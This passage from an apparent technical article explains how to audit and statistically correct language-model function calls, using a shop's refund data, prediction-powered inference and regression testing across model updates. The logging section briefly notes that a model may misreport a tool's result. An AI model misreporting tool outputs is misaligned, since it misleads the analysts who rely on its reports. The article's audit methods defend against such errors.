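To find out how often the model is wrong on its own data, a company needs an audit sample: a random set of calls that people check in order to estimate the error rate of all of them. For the shop's 10,000 requests, it would work like this:

1. A program draws the sample at random from the full list. The low-confidence calls that staff have already reviewed won't do, because they contain more errors than the rest.
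2. Two people independently write the correct call for each request. They see the request, the tool definition and the date, but not the model's call.
3. They settle their disagreements, which also reveal requests that are ambiguous.
4. A program compares the two sets of calls by parsed structure, runs the corrected calls and compares the results.
5. The report gives error rates by type (wrong tool, date, country or status) and by every group that the analysis will compare.

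Hiding the model's call matters because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) lists this as a weakness of its labelling form, which showed the model's verdict. As in benchmark scoring, the comparison in step 4 must ignore harmless differences in format. In an earlier run of Necula's experiment, the instructions didn't specify how to label ranking entries or units, and the score with retries and error messages was 53.3% instead of 76.7%.

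If an audit of n calls finds an error rate e, the 95% margin is roughly

±1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n).

If 24 of 300 calls contain errors, the error rate is 8% with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 11%. Halving the margin requires four times as many calls, and reducing it to one point would require about 2,800 calls.

The formula fails when the audit finds no errors, since it gives a margin of zero. The upper 95% bound is then the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

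(1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If an audit of n calls finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 calls is therefore compatible with about 100 wrong calls among 10,000. If those 300 calls came equally from ten countries, each country would have only 30, and finding no errors in one country would leave an upper bound of almost 10% on its error rate.

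A small audit can reveal a large difference between groups. With 150 audited messages from each country, the shop would expect about 3 wrong German dates and 30 wrong American ones. The pooled error rate of 11% would hide this difference. Detecting a smaller difference takes a much larger sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 5%, the shop would have to audit about 600 messages per group.

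### Correcting a measured share

An audit can also correct a result. Suppose the model files 10,000 customer messages by calling a function with a `topic`, and it gives 12% of them the topic `refund_request`. The audit produces two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real refund requests that the model labels as such, here 0.85. Specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly labels as something else, here 0.95. If t is the true share of refund requests, the measured share p consists of real requests that the model found and other messages that it mislabelled:

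p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75%.

So about 875 customers asked for a refund, not 1,200. The model found 744 of them and wrongly added 456 other messages. Even at a specificity of 95%, it produces many false positives because other messages outnumber refund requests by more than ten to one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) likewise finds that false positives dominate the error when a category is rare.

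Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also work out the direction of the bias. The raw share is too high when the true share is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

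and too low when it is above. With the shop's figures, the dividing line is 0.05/0.20 = 25%.

The correction can produce negative rates. If the model had labelled only 4% of messages as refund requests, the formula would give −1.25%, which would suggest that the audit's specificity estimate is too low for these messages or imprecise. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked conversations for defects, missed most of them and in one setting reported none. When a checker misses that many defects, no formula can recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero.

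Comparisons between groups need a separate error rate for each group. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows that if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the false positives cancel in the difference. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so equal error rates can shrink a difference but can't create one. In the shop's case, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 4 points.

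When a judge's error rates differ between models, applying one shared correction can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Using separate error rates brought the estimated difference close to zero, but with an interval of more than 50 points on either side. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and an analyst in that situation needs a better judge or more human labels rather than another correction formula.

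### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

The misclassification correction uses the audit only to estimate error rates. Other methods also use the audited answers themselves. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, starts with the model's average over the N unaudited items and subtracts its average error in the n audited ones:

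estimate = (1/N) Σ f(unaudited) − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)(audited).

Here f is the model's answer and Y the correct one, each 1 for a refund request and 0 otherwise. In an audit of 1,000 messages, the shop would expect about 46 false refund requests and 13 missed ones, so the model overstates the share by about 3.25 points. The estimate is 12% − 3.25% = 8.75%, with a 95% margin of

±1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N).

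The table compares the methods for the shop, assuming that the audit's counts match the expected ones.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 12% | ±0.6 points |
| Audited messages only | 8.75% | ±1.8 points |
| Misclassification correction | 8.75% | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.75% | ±1.6 points |
| The same with a tuned weight | 8.75% | ±1.3 points |

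The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin but is the only wrong one, because its margin covers random variation but not the model's errors. The misclassification correction does slightly worse than ignoring the model and counting refund requests in the audit, but it lets the shop reuse the error rates. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same next month, the shop can correct that month's figure without a new audit, even if the true share has changed.

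The last row uses a version of the method from *PPI++* (2023), which adjusts how much weight the model's answers get. The original method can give a wider interval than the audit alone when the model is inaccurate. PPI++ gives an inaccurate model's answers little weight and relies mostly on the audit. For the shop, the best weight is about 0.54, and the margin is as narrow as an audit of nearly 1,800 messages alone would give.

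Analysts often want more than a single share. They may want to know how refund requests vary with country, product and month, which takes a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this. It replaces each answer with a corrected value,

Ỹ = g + (R/a) × (Y − g),

and the analyst runs the regression on the corrected values. The prediction g comes from a statistical model that predicts the correct answer from the language model's label and other known facts. R is 1 if people audited the item and 0 if they didn't, and a is the probability that the audit would select it.

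Suppose the audit selects one message in ten and, for simplicity, g is the language model's label. An unaudited message keeps its label. If an audited message has the label 1 but isn't a refund request, its corrected value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. This value isn't a valid label, but it corrects the sum. Among ten such errors, people audit one on average, and its −9 cancels the nine unaudited false 1s.

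This method works however biased the model is, provided that the analyst knows each item's probability of being audited, a, and that a is never zero. The shop may audit American messages at twice the rate of German ones if it records both rates, but it may not skip messages in a language that no auditor reads or let staff choose the ones that look suspicious. Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that the audited and unaudited items come from the same distribution, which a simple random sample ensures. Both methods also treat the human answers as correct, so an auditor who misunderstands the shop's financial year would introduce that error into every estimate.

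### Do unchecked results change conclusions?

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They found the same problem in a real set of 500 texts about misinformation, where a model's labels were 77.6% accurate and intervals based on them contained the true share in 0.6% of trials. Adding 100 human labels with the design-based method raised that to 96.2%.

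The largest study, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a party manifesto takes a right-wing economic position. It tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each model's labels. The paper defines "LLM hacking" as a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

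The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. With GPT-4o's labels, tests found a difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, tests missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed its direction in 4.3%. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold of statistical significance. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain.

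Baumann and colleagues tested models on labelling text, not on calling tools. Many of their tasks require judgement, and the risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks about ideology and framing. A call with a country and two dates usually has a clearer right answer. GPT-4o is also an old model. The 31% therefore doesn't estimate the risk for function calling, but the mechanism applies to any analysis that treats a model's output as a measurement.

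With 100 human labels and no model labels, false positives fell to around 10%. The statistical corrections brought them to about the nominal 5%, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. An analyst who must not miss a real difference needs a larger audit.

Analyses can disagree even when every call is correct. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents with different models and personas tested the same hypothesis on the same data. Their conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies, according to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), and 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes one of the human studies, in which 73 teams tested a single hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. For the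 refund question, an analyst could run all six defensible combinations of period and status and report whether the conclusion holds for each.

### Known totals and records

Comparing results with totals from another source is cheaper than an audit and covers every call. The shop could check that:

- paid refunds match the payment provider's payouts for the same dates
- the counts for all countries add up to the total in the accounts
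- the four quarters add up to the year
- the number of refunds never exceeds the number of orders they could belong to

If the accounts show 412 refunds for Germany and the function returned 381, comparing the two counts reveals the missing week that the model couldn't detect. Comparing overall totals can't reveal errors that offset each other, such as a refund that the model assigns to Austria instead of Germany.

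Rules about what is possible catch further errors. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), AI agents created simulations of factories. Checking that each simulation could be built and run caught none of the 30 silent errors, while checks of its behaviour flagged 16. Fifteen of the errors were the same mistake, counting a worker as busy during a break, and the rule that nothing may be busy while its station is stopped caught them all. Checks of this kind did not catch misreadings of the specification.

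When a total doesn't match, someone has to find the cause, and that requires a record of each call:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-06T10:42:07+01:00",
  "request": "How many refunds did we give German customers last quarter?",
  "model": "exact version, not just the product name",
  "prompt_version": "support-14",
  "tools_version": "refund-tools-3",
  "call": {
    "name": "count_refunds",
    "arguments": {
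      "country": "DE",
      "start_date": "2026-07-01",
      "end_date": "2026-09-30",
      "status": "paid"
    }
  },
  "raw_result": {"status": "ok", "count": 412}
}
```

The two version labels should identify the full text of the prompt and the tool definitions, because changing a description can change the call. The time determines which dates "last quarter" refers to. The raw result has to come from the function, not the model's answer, because the model may misreport it.

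An analyst can use this record to check whether a figure changed because of the data or function, or because the model wrote a different call. Rerunning the stored call tests the data and function without the model. Sending the stored request to the model again, with the original date, tests whether it still writes the same call. Necula also saved copies of the Eurostat data before the experiment and confirmed that the live data matched them during each run, so later revisions couldn't make a correct answer look wrong.

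### Rerunning a fixed test set

An audit covers only one combination of model, prompt and tools. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. For function calling, a change to a tool definition should also trigger a run.

A newer model can do worse on particular requests even if it is better on average, as the Claude models that added invented fields to Pi's edit tool did. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how often an update turns a right answer into a wrong one:

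negative flip rate = P(new version wrong, given old version right).

One study compared old and new versions of small open-weight models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125, and each update failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger commercial models may regress less when updated. No single warning sign predicted these failures across tasks and updates, so rerunning the tests is the dependable way to find them.

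Average accuracy can hide most of the changes an update makes. Suppose the shop has 300 test requests, and an update corrects nine calls and breaks six. Accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, but 5% of the calls have changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking the share of test requests whose outcome differs between versions and inspecting those requests. It counts only changes in the type of outcome, such as answering instead of abstaining, so the shop should also compare the arguments. Otherwise, it would miss a call that now counts requested refunds instead of paid ones.

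Behaviour can also change without an announced update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The paper's suspected cause is a hidden change in the vendor's system, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. Running each request in the fixed set several times on a schedule would help to distinguish these explanations.

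Even an update that improves accuracy can distort an analysis over time. Suppose an update in July raises the specificity of the `refund_request` label from 0.95 to 0.97 and changes nothing else. The measured share of refund requests falls from 12% to 10.2%, although customers ask for refunds exactly as often as before. The shop could mistake this for a real decline. To avoid that error, it can run both versions on the same month of messages, audit a new random sample under the new version, and correct each period with its own error rates.
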